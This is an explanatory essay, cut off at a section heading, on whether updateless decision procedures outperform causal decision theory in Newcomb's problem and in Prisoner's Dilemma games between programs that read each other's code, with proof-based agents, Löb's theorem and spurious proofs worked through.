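# Do updateless decision procedures beat causal decision theory when agents can read each other's code?

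## The question, the three decision procedures and the game

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose among its options. Most decision theorists broadly agree that the agent should assign each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome (the outcome's utility), weight those numbers by probability, and take the option with the highest weighted average. They disagree about how to work out the probability of each outcome if the agent took a given option. Causal decision theory (CDT), the academic standard, counts only what the option would cause. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), two rivals that took shape in online discussions in 2009, also count things that depend on the choice without being caused by it, such as another party's prediction of it.

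In most everyday decisions the three procedures lead to the same act. They can differ when other parties know something about how the agent decides, and the clearest example is a game between computer programs that can read each other's source code. In 2009 and 2010 a few writers built small formal games in which a timeless or updateless agent earns strictly more than a causal one in the same position. In November 2010, one participant in an online argument over these theories cited those games and said he did not know of "any formalization (or any fuzzy real-world situation) where the opposite is true".

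That remark suggests that the causal agent never earns more, and a single well-specified game in which it does would refute this. To judge whether a game qualifies, we need to know exactly what each procedure computes and what "earns more" means when the opponent's move can depend on who is playing.

### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

CDT exists because correlation is a poor guide to action. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares (2014) gives the example of a fortune teller who can read people's destinies off their palms and a surgeon who will alter a palm for $10. A good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10, at even odds. People with auspicious palms do well in life, so someone who went by the correlation would pay for the surgery. A CDT agent sets its act to "surgery" in its model of the world, changes only what the surgery causes (the palm and the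 bill), and calculates an average payoff of $45. It then sets the act to "no surgery", calculates $55, and declines the surgery.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the general rule a compact form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reproduces. The agent picks the act *A* that maximises

$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i \wedge A)$$

Each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now, and the *U* term is the utility of doing *A* if that hypothesis is true. The probability of *K* does not depend on *A*, so the probabilities of everything outside the agent's causal influence stay the same whichever option it considers. This includes the probabilities of another player's moves in a separate room.

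Newcomb's problem is the best-known case against this rule. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Its predictions of this kind have been right 99% of the time.

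A CDT agent treats the contents of the opaque box as unaffected by its choice. If the million is there with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* times a million and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calculates an expected payoff of $11,000 for an agent who predictably takes both boxes and $990,000 for one who predictably takes only the opaque box.

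Causal decision theorists know this and stand by two-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since the predictor favours people disposed to one-box, and each of those people still forgoes $1,000 by not taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist can even grant that a rational person who expected the problem would train herself to one-box beforehand, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake when the moment comes.

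### Timeless and updateless decision theory

TDT differs from CDT in what the agent imagines varying. The difference is easiest to see on a causal graph of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, with a node for each variable and arrows for influence. A CDT agent cuts the arrows into the node for its physical act, sets that node to each option in turn, and recomputes everything downstream. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a TDT agent instead performs "surgery on the node representing the logical output of that computation", where "that computation" is the one the agent is using to decide.

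The act lies downstream of that node, and so does any accurate prediction of it, because the predictor had to work out what the same computation returns. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, neither causes the other to do so, and it makes little sense to imagine one getting a different sum while the other stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent therefore compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both, and takes one. It also declines the palm surgery, as the CDT agent does, because a person's destiny is not a computation of her decision.

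The 2017 paper gave the TDT and UDT family a new name, functional decision theory (FDT), and stated the two rules in parallel form:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\right)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\right)$$

Here *V* is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* and *G* are its probabilities and its graph, and "do" marks the surgery. The second rule needs a graph with arrows from mathematical facts to the things that depend on them. Pearl had shown how to infer causal arrows from data, but nobody had shown how to infer these logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares called that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

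UDT makes a further change, to the role of evidence. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to put themselves in the place of an algorithm that has access to its own source code and to a string of input holding everything it remembers and perceives. The world is a program, or a list of candidate programs, that calls this algorithm somewhere. The algorithm works out how those programs would run for each output it might return, and returns the output with the best expected result. Dai's first version chose an output for the one input at hand. A revision of February 2010 had the agent choose the whole table of responses at once, and UDT now usually means this later version. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity it maximises as

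$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *f* is a policy (a mapping from every possible input to an output), *E* is a possible history of the world, and *M* is the probability of that history on the supposition that the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best policy without looking at any input. Then it receives its input and returns whatever the policy lists for it. What UDT holds fixed is the initial spread of probability over the ways the world might be. An observation tells the agent which entry of the table to use and leaves the odds behind the table alone.

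Dai illustrated the point with a wager called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100. A fair coin lands heads, and a stranger asks for the money. Had the coin landed tails, the stranger would have paid the agent $10,000 if he had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads expects only to lose $100, so it refuses. A UDT agent averages over both outcomes of the coin. With an infallible predictor, the policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while the policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So it pays, even though the coin has landed heads and it is certain to lose $100.

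TDT in its original form updates on observations, so it is not a version of UDT. FDT is closer to UDT. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares present it as choosing among acts, but they say they prefer a version that chooses among policies.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. They choose separately, and in the one-shot version they play only once. The standard payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

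| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting earns 1 + *p* more, whatever *p* is. Two CDT players therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

In a program game, each player is a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the payoffs come from the same table. Source code is text, so a program can compare it with other text, run it, or search for a proof about what it would return. If each program begins by running the other, neither finishes. The people who submit the programs are playing a larger game, in which they choose the programs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium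 if neither submitter would gain by changing only their own program.

A program that reasons about its own decision also needs its own text. It can build that text when it runs, using a technique called quining. The program stores a template with a gap in it, then fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces its own complete source. It can't simply store a full copy of itself, because a text that held that copy and anything else would be longer than itself. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, of 1938, guarantees that such a construction is always available, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show that the self-reference in their formula is harmless. An agent can hold a description of its own procedure without knowing in advance what the procedure will return.

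When a program plays against an exact copy of itself, each copy reads source code identical to its own. The input doesn't indicate which player a program is, so both copies run the same code on the same input. If the code uses no randomness, they must return the same move.

Suppose the code implements CDT. Each copy treats the other's move as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. It compares an expected payoff of 3*p* for cooperating with 1 + 4*p* for defecting, so it defects, and each copy earns 1. Reading the opponent's code doesn't help, because even if the agent is certain that its copy will make the same move, its comparison still includes the impossible case in which it defects and the copy cooperates.

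Suppose instead that the code implements UDT. The agent asks what its policy should return on reading this text. If the policy returns "cooperate", both copies cooperate and the agent gets 3. If it returns "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates. A TDT agent does the same, because it sees itself as setting the output of a computation that its copy also runs. Soares and Fallenstein work through this case with slightly different payoffs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) and stress that the agent's motive is selfish, since it gives no weight to what its copy earns.

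The resemblance need not be perfect. If the opponent matches the agent's move with probability *q*, whichever move that is, cooperating earns an average of 3*q* and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperating earns more when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, a figure that Soares and Fallenstein use, cooperating averages 2.7 and defecting averages 1.4.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that if someone could rewrite one copy after the copying and leave the other alone, the best edit would be to make it defect. CDT is right about this case. But someone writing code that will run as both players is choosing what both copies do, and the best program for that purpose cooperates.

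### What counts as doing better

In the exact-copy case, the comparison is by pairs, between what two CDT programs earn playing each other and what two UDT programs earn playing each other. Comparison by replacement puts one agent and then another in the same position, against the same opponent. A third method is to let many agents of several kinds meet at random and average what each kind earns. The November 2010 remark was about agents "in the same situation", which on its face means replacement.

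Three kinds of program earn the following with the standard payoffs, assuming that all UDT programs are copies of one another and can work out what the other two kinds will do.

| Earnings of | against an unconditional cooperator | against a CDT program | against a UDT program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **CDT program** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **UDT program** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

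Comparison by replacement uses the scores within a column, comparison by pairs uses the scores on the diagonal, and a population result is the average across a row. UDT comes first or ties for first on all of them. Unconditional cooperators beat CDT programs 3 to 1 by pairs, but they lose to CDT in every column by replacement, and in a population with equal numbers of all three kinds they average 1 against CDT's 2.33. Hardly anyone would recommend cooperating with every opponent regardless of its code, so a win by pairs is weak evidence on its own.

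When agents read each other imperfectly, the methods can also give conflicting results for the updateless family. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, and a population split equally between unconditional cooperators, FDT agents, and defectors who stand in for CDT agents. Each agent gets a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time, and FDT agents cooperate only when the signal reads "FDT". In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1.

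FDT agents outscore CDT agents only when they meet other FDT agents. In those meetings an FDT agent earns 6.7, where a CDT agent would earn 4.3. Against a CDT agent, an FDT agent earns 3.85 where another CDT agent would earn 4, because it occasionally misreads the signal and cooperates with a defector. It also earns 0.15 less than a CDT agent would against cooperators. So CDT wins if we keep a CDT opponent fixed and change only the agent facing it, but FDT wins in the population. Topper found that this lead disappeared when the agents' signals about each other were right 60% of the time or less. FDT agents then always defected and did exactly as well as CDT agents.

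Replacing one agent with another in "the same place" is also ambiguous, and much of the dispute over CDT depends on how the phrase is read. In Newcomb's problem, it could mean the same contents in the opaque box or the same predictor. Wolfgang Schwarz observes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing in any given situation, yet one-boxers end up richer. The same ambiguity arises in the program game. If we hold the opponent's move fixed when we swap the agents, the one that defects always earns more, but if we hold the opponent's program fixed, its move may change with the agent it reads. The second interpretation fits this game more naturally because the programs read each other's source code.

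That interpretation allows easy counterexamples. An opponent could cooperate if the text it receives is one particular CDT program and defect against everything else. The CDT program would defect and get 5, while a UDT program in its place could get at most 1. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that problems like this exist for every theory. A mind reader could pay a million dollars to the followers of any theory she liked, but the payment would not be evidence that the theory gives good advice.

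To exclude such cases, writers on the subject restrict the comparison to extensional problems, often called "fair" ones, where the payoff depends only on the act taken, not on the procedure that produced it. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor responds to a forecast of the act and treats every predictable one-boxer alike. A program game qualifies if the opponent's move depends only on what the other program would return, not on how that program was written.

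Definitions of a fair problem also differ in how much behaviour "the act" covers. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a problem is fair for TDT if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the input it actually received. For updateless theories, the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any input. Counterfactual mugging is fair only in this wider sense, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

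Even the narrow definition includes some awkward cases. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that penalizes any player who takes the same action as a stored copy of an FDT agent. The copy's action is fixed, so the payoff depends only on what the player does, yet an FDT agent always loses while a CDT agent might win. They consider this unfair to the FDT agent and would rather compare its score with a CDT agent's score in the matching game, where the stored copy is of a CDT agent. But they had no general method for turning a problem aimed at one agent into the corresponding problem for another.

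## The first formal examples, 2009 to 2010

Dai published his proposal on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, but nobody could have run it yet. The agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has to trace how the world would run for each output it might return. This is easy when the world calls the agent's own code, S, as a subroutine. It is harder when the world never calls S but contains a different subroutine that always returns the same output. The output of S still determines what happens in that world, but to take this into account, the agent has to recognize that the two pieces of code are equivalent. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply beliefs about such matters, and left open how to build one. TDT had a similar gap because it lacked a graph of logical dependencies.

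In the summer of 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote online as cousin_it, filled the gap with agents that search for proofs. They work in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, which can also describe programs and proofs encoded as numbers. A program can check a proof by verifying that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Only finitely many proofs fit within a given length, so an agent can check them all in finite time. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalisation. He traced the ideas back through Vladimir Nesov's "ambient control" to Dai's UDT, and then to Yudkowsky's TDT.

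### A program that proves its own output

Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) opens with a puzzle about what a certain program returns. The program can build its own source code by quining, and it checks every proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 if the search fails.

Both answers look consistent. The program could return 1 because it found a proof that it would, or 0 because there was no such proof to find. Several readers guessed 0, reasoning that the program would need its output before computing it. The right answer is 1, which follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

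Write □*P* for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves *P*". Löb's theorem is then

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA}\vdash \Box P\to P,\ \text{ then } \mathrm{PA}\vdash P$$

The condition on the left amounts to "if PA proves *P*, then *P* is true". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only when it proves *P* anyway, although the condition looks as if it should hold for every *P*. Suppose *P* is "0 = 1". If PA could prove that a proof of 0 = 1 would make 0 equal to 1, it could also prove that no such proof exists, and so that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, unless PA is in fact inconsistent.

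Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* illustrates the idea with the sentence *S*, "If *S* is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Suppose *S* is provable, and that whatever is provable is true. Then *S* is true, and since *S* is provable, I am Santa Claus. This shows that if *S* is provable, then I am Santa Claus, which is what *S* says. So we have proved *S*, and I am Santa Claus. The mistake is assuming that provable sentences are true, which Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove in general. When PA can prove that a particular sentence *P* is true if it is provable, the same argument gives a valid proof of *P*.

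The formal version needs three facts about provability. (a) If PA proves *X*, then PA proves □*X*. (b) PA proves that if □(*X* → *Y*) and □*X*, then □*Y*. (c) PA proves □*X* → □□*X*. It also needs the diagonal lemma, the counterpart of quining in logic, which gives a sentence *S* that PA proves equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA.

1. *S* ↔ (□*S* → *P*), by the diagonal lemma.
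2. □*S* → □(□*S* → *P*), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*), from line 2 by (b).
4. □*S* → □□*S*, by (c).
5. □*S* → □*P*, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □*P* → *P*, the condition of the theorem.
7. □*S* → *P*, from lines 5 and 6.
8. *S*, because line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □*S*, from line 8 by (a).
10. *P*, from lines 7 and 9.

Let *P* be "the program returns 1". If a proof of *P* exists, the program will find it and return 1. PA can prove this conditional, □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves *P*, so the program finds that proof and returns 1.

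This derivation ignores the limit on proof length. The wiki page with the full argument, Cousin it's *AI cooperation in practice*, repeats it in twelve steps and attaches a limit to every mention of provability. The limits have to grow because each step makes a proof longer. The move from line 8 to line 9 is delicate because the proof of *S* has to fit within the limit that *S* itself mentions. Slepnev thought it would fit because a proof only needs to write the limit down, and a short expression can name a very large number. He admitted that this part of the argument was very rough and that he had been studying the logic for only four days. Later authors proved bounded versions of Löb's theorem with explicit conditions on the lengths.

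The program on the wiki page looks first for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. It returns 1 because its author put that search first. One reader asked why the same argument doesn't show that it returns 2. For that, PA would have to prove that if there is a proof of "the program returns 2", the program returns 2. But the program looks for a proof of "the program returns 1" first, so PA would also have to rule out such a proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this would require PA to rule out its own inconsistency, and it has no short way to do that.

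### Two programs that prove they will match

Slepnev's second puzzle is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Program A receives the source code of program B and looks for a proof that A and B return the same move. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. B follows the same rule but may differ in its code, proof system and limit on proof length. We call any such program a matching program.

The rule formalises a strategy that Yudkowsky had described in words: cooperate if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Until then, people on the site could implement this only with a program that compared the opponent's text with its own, a test game theorists had already used. Such a program defects against an opponent that differs from it by one renamed variable. Slepnev wanted programs to cooperate even if they had nothing in common except the rule, such as a human-built AI and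 an extraterrestrial "crystalloid" one.

Let *E* be the sentence "A and B return the same move", and let □*E* now mean that A's and B's proof systems both prove *E* within their limits. The cooperative outcome follows in six lines.

1. If □*E*, then A finds its proof of *E* and cooperates, as A's code shows.
2. If □*E*, then B finds its proof of *E* and cooperates, as B's code shows.
3. So if □*E*, both cooperate, which makes their moves the same: □*E* → *E*.
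4. Both proof systems can prove line 3, because it takes only a reading of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, applied to this joint □, both systems prove *E*.
6. Each program finds its proof and cooperates, and each earns 3.

Each system only has to be strong enough to prove facts (b) and (c) about the joint □, so the two don't have to be equivalent. PA is more than strong enough to prove both facts.

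Mutual defection would also have made *E* true, and one reader thought this broke the rule. If A and an opponent that always defects both defect, their moves match, so A should find a proof of this and cooperate, and then the moves no longer match. Slepnev replied that A defects, because if it cooperated, it would have found a proof that the moves match when they don't. This argument assumes that A's proof system proves only truths, which the system can't prove about itself. A could still prove that it defects by tracing its whole search to the end, but that proof would be far longer than the limit, so A never finds a proof that the moves match.

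A CDT program in A's place receives the same source code, treats the opponent's move as fixed, and defects. With the standard payoffs, the two kinds of program earn the following.

| Earnings of | against a matching program | against a CDT program | against an unconditional defector | against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching program** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **CDT program** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

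The first column shows Slepnev's result, in which the matching program earns 3 and the CDT program earns 1 against the same opponent. The matching program never cooperates with a defector.

CDT does better in the last column, where the opponent always cooperates. There, "A and B return the same move" reduces to "A cooperates", which puts A in the same position as in the first puzzle. It proves that it cooperates, does so, and gets 3, while a CDT program would get 5. So a fully specified game that favours CDT was available in the summer of 2010. The game doesn't refute the November remark, because the matching program isn't an updateless agent. It never compares payoffs, and Slepnev himself pointed out that it doesn't maximise utility. A UDT agent would defect against an unconditional cooperator and get 5.

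Nesov suggested giving the program a list of outcomes in order of preference. It would first look for a proof that it defects while the opponent cooperates, and defect if it found one. Otherwise, it would look for a proof of mutual cooperation. This exploits the unconditional cooperator, but it makes the derivation above harder. To show that a proof of mutual cooperation leads A to cooperate, PA must now also show that A's first search failed, and PA has trouble proving that something is unprovable. Other commenters suggested making the first search much shorter than the second. A proof in the second search could then list every candidate from the first and check that each one fails, although that list grows exponentially. Nesov added a note that his scheme was "not obviously possible".

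None of these programs was practical. Slepnev guessed that the proof of *E* would be about 10,000 symbols long, which means trying roughly 2 to the power of 10,000 candidates. Another commenter estimated that a home computer could check every proof of length 50, and that a computer the size of the universe could check every proof of length 500. A clever search could find the proof sooner when one exists, but a program facing an unconditional defector must check every candidate before it can defect.

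### Newcomb's problem as a program

On 12 August 2010 Slepnev published a different algorithm, which does compare payoffs, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Slepnev models the world as a program that takes no input, calls the agent somewhere in its code, and returns the agent's utility. The agent has the source code of the world and of itself, and nothing is random. Newcomb's problem can then be written in four lines of code, where 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both.

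```
def world():
    opaque_box = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

The first call to the agent is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent searches all proofs up to its length limit and collects every theorem of the form "if agent() returns *A*, then world() returns *U*". It then returns the *A* from the theorem with the largest *U*. This is the simplest form of proof-based UDT. Later versions replaced the length limit with an oracle that determines whether any program halts.

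The agent takes one box, for the following reasons.

1. Put 1 in place of both calls and the world returns $1,000,000. Put 2 in place of both and it returns $1,000. PA can therefore prove "if agent() returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000" and "if agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000". Both proofs are short, and neither looks inside the agent.
2. Suppose the agent returned 2. It returns the act with the largest proved payoff, so it must have proved a payoff of at least $1,000,000 for two-boxing.
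3. In that case the condition "agent() returns 2" is true, and PA proves only truths, so the world really would pay at least $1,000,000 to an agent that returned 2.
4. But the world pays such an agent $1,000. So the agent doesn't return 2. It returns 1 and gets $1,000,000.

The agent is a fixed program, so it can return only one value, and a theorem about what happens if it returns the other value has a false condition. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it. Since the agent doesn't return 2, the statement "If agent() returns 2, world() returns a billion" is true. The agent doesn't prove this statement because, if it did, it would return 2. The condition would then be true and the statement false, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent also can't find a short proof that it won't return 2, because the billion-dollar theorem would follow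 from it in one more step.

We can prove from outside that the agent takes one box, because we assume that PA is sound. The agent can't assume this, and because it doesn't know its own decision, it can still compare the two options. A commenter unintentionally showed what would happen if it did know, by proposing to add the agent's decision rule to its axioms. Roughly, the new axiom was that if one act implies a higher payoff than another, the agent doesn't take the other. Given the two theorems in step 1, the axiom yields "agent() doesn't return 2". It follows that returning 2 implies a payoff of a billion, so the axiom also yields "agent() doesn't return 1". The agent has to return one or the other, so the axioms contradict each other.

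To run CDT in this world, we have to treat the two calls separately. A CDT agent varies the second call, which is its act, and holds the first call, which is the prediction, fixed, so it takes both boxes and returns 2. Both calls run the same code, so the prediction is also 2, and the world returns $1,000.

In a comment under the post, Benja Fallenstein described the general idea behind CDT in similar terms. Physics, in this description, is a function that takes the state of the world and returns the state one instant later. For each act, CDT takes the state at the moment of decision, replaces the agent with a version that has decided on that act, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs physics forward. Fallenstein had once thought that a decision theory needed only these physical counterfactuals. They lead to defection against an exact copy, because replacing one player doesn't change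 the copy. Slepnev's algorithm instead uses logical counterfactuals, which concern what would happen if a given program returned a different result.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy fits the same format. The world program calls the agent and its copy, then looks up the payoff. PA can prove that identical programs with identical input return the same move, so the agent proves that cooperating yields a payoff of 3 and defecting yields 1. Steps 2 to 4 then apply, and the agent cooperates.

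| | CDT program | Proof-based UDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, against a copy of itself** | 1 | 3 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, against an unconditional cooperator** | 5 | 5 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, against an unconditional defector** | 1 | 1 |

One reader asked why the proofs were needed, since an agent could replace the calls to itself with each constant in turn, run the world, and keep the constant with the best result. Slepnev agreed that this works whenever the calls appear explicitly in the world's code. The proof search does better when the world contains other code that provably returns the same value as the agent, the case Dai had left to mathematical intuition.

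The Löb argument for cooperation fails when the opponent is another proof-based UDT agent with different code. If PA proves that the two agents make the same move, each agent can prove that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. To complete the argument, PA would have to prove from this that both agents cooperate. But each agent acts on the largest payoff anywhere in its search, so PA would first have to rule out a proof that defecting yields 42. That again requires PA to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The matching program avoids this problem because a single proof is enough to make it cooperate.

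Slepnev thought that even slightly unequal payoffs would cause the same breakdown, and he doubted that any one utility-maximising algorithm could play all games well. If one could, playing it against itself would give a unique fair answer to every bargaining problem, and he thought such an answer very unlikely to exist.

### Spurious proofs

The discussion under the August post produced a compromise between the two algorithms. The new program defects unless it finds a pair of proofs, one that cooperating yields some payoff and one that defecting yields a lower payoff. One pair is enough to make it cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies and it cooperates with differently written versions of itself. Its proposer also expected it to defect against an unconditional cooperator. Slepnev resisted the idea at first but later called it really good.

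Löb's theorem makes this program cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. Let *T* be the sentence "if I cooperate I get 3, and if I defect I get 0". If *T* has a proof, the program finds it and cooperates. It then gets 3, so the first half of *T* is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't defect and a conditional with a false condition is true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □*T* → *T*. By Löb's theorem it then proves *T*, and the program cooperates and earns 3, although defecting would have earned it 5.

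A proof like this is called spurious. The proof is valid, but its theorem is misleading about what would have happened if the agent had taken the rejected act. The theorem is true only because the agent rejects the act, and the agent rejects the act because of the theorem.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and builds an agent that has this problem. The agent checks a proof it receives from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent takes that act. Otherwise it solves the problem itself. Suppose it has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and the outside source is a program that searches for a proof of "taking the $5 pays $5, and taking the $10 pays nothing" and gives the agent any proof it finds. If such a proof exists, the agent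 takes the $5, which makes the sentence true. So by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and the agent takes the $5, whereas a CDT agent would take the $10.

The algorithm of August 2010 avoids this error if its search limit is long enough. It always finishes the search, so it also finds the correct proof that taking the $10 pays $10. To take the $5 anyway, it would need to have proved that doing so pays at least $10, which is false. It can still take the $5 if the correct proof is too long for the search. An agent that acts on the first proofs it finds can also do so if it finds them in the wrong order. The choice between bills is therefore a formal case in which CDT earns more than an agent in the updateless family, but the loss comes from how that agent handles proofs. UDT as Dai defined it would take the $10.

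The danger remains if probabilities replace proofs. A commenter on the August post imagined an agent that uses a subroutine to assign probabilities to logical statements and then maximises expected utility. Suppose act 1 would yield 1,000 and act 2 would yield 5. The subroutine could give 99% to "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes act 2, it gets 5". The agent would then take act 2, which makes both statements true, the first because the agent doesn't take act 1. So checking that Dai's mathematical intuition gives high probability to true statements isn't enough to make it safe.

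### The claim of November 2010 and the objection to it

By November 2010 the new theories had a persistent critic on the site where Dai, Yudkowsky and Slepnev published. Another participant had told the critic that some decision theories for an AI did strictly better than CDT and could not be exploited. The critic called that marketing hype and said that even the theories' proponents admitted they did worse than CDT on some problems. When someone asked for an example, the critic answered that nobody had described TDT well enough to calculate what it would do in an arbitrary problem.

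The November remark was a reply to this critic. Its author said he knew of no formalised situation favouring CDT. He conceded that no decision theory met the critic's standard, since the world isn't formalised well enough, but pointed to Slepnev's recent posts, whose winning agents he described as "of a more TDT (actually, UDT) type".

A comment of 9 November in the thread links to *AI cooperation in practice*. The other post by Slepnev that fits the description, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, supports the claim better. Its agent maximises utility, and it earns a thousand times as much as a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and three times as much against a copy of itself. *AI cooperation in practice* shows that programs with different code can cooperate, but its program isn't updateless and does worse than CDT against an unconditional cooperator. So there were sound arguments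 that an updateless agent sometimes does strictly better than a CDT agent. But the only support for the claim that it never does strictly worse was that nobody had produced a counterexample, about three months after the first of these agents appeared.

Slepnev had been more cautious in August. He considered Newcomb's problem fair, but not the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, because every known way to cooperate required each program to inspect how the other reached its decision. A matching program responds to more than its opponent's move, since it would defect against a program that cooperates for reasons too complicated to prove within the limit.

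The critic also argued that saying CDT "loses" should mean that it earns less than a rival in the same situation and against the same opponent. Two CDT players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma can't see each other's code, so the critic thought that advocates of the new theories were "opening a communication channel that didn't exist in the original game statement", and that CDT had no way to use this channel.

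This is right about the ordinary game. Slepnev's results don't show that an updateless agent earns more than a CDT agent against a stranger whose reasoning it can't inspect. A 2009 comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already raised such a case. Two people each design an AI, and each receives whatever their own AI earns. The AIs first face problems such as Newcomb's and counterfactual mugging, then play one Prisoner's Dilemma with their source code hidden from each other. If the designers would defect in a one-shot game, it seems they should program their AIs to defect too, even if that means writing an exception into an updateless algorithm.

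The objection is weaker against the program game, where the CDT program receives the same input as its rival. It doesn't use that input, because defecting scores higher against either move. It scores lower overall because its opponent can also read its code and prove that it will defect. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't need full access to the code. As someone in the thread pointed out, one-boxers make more money on average than two-boxers if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

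One defender of the theories asked instead what general commitment a CDT agent would want to make and publish if the channel existed. The critic replied that a CDT agent would pretend to be a TDT agent whenever that helped it, and would keep statistics on how often such claims were honest. The critic also asked why the rules should forbid this when they allowed the other side to invent a channel on which nobody could lie.

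Pretending doesn't work in Slepnev's game. A matching program cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will make the same move, and if its proof system is sound, no program can give it such a proof and then defect. The critic's point is stronger outside the game. Source code is evidence of what a player will do only if that code is what will run and nobody changes it in the meantime. An agent that makes itself predictable in this way also gives up the ability to learn from experience and act differently, at least temporarily. The critic added that game theorists already had simpler ways to make commitments binding, such as an exchange of hostages.

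The critic also distinguished the programmer from the program, since the programmer decides earlier, with different information and perhaps different goals. A theory of what programmers should write isn't automatically better than a theory of what an agent should do, because they concern different questions. On this view, defenders of CDT can accept every payoff in Slepnev's examples and hold that he had found good advice for people who write programs.

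The critic then asked for a more concrete example than Newcomb's problem: what would a TDT agent play in the standard game of Chicken? The replies led to the first proposed counterexample.

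## The first proposed counterexamples, 2010 to 2011

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is a crash. MathWorld's *Chicken Game* lists three Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, each driver chooses at random with fixed odds. CDT alone doesn't determine which act is best, because that depends on what the agent expects the other driver to do.

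### Chicken between identical agents

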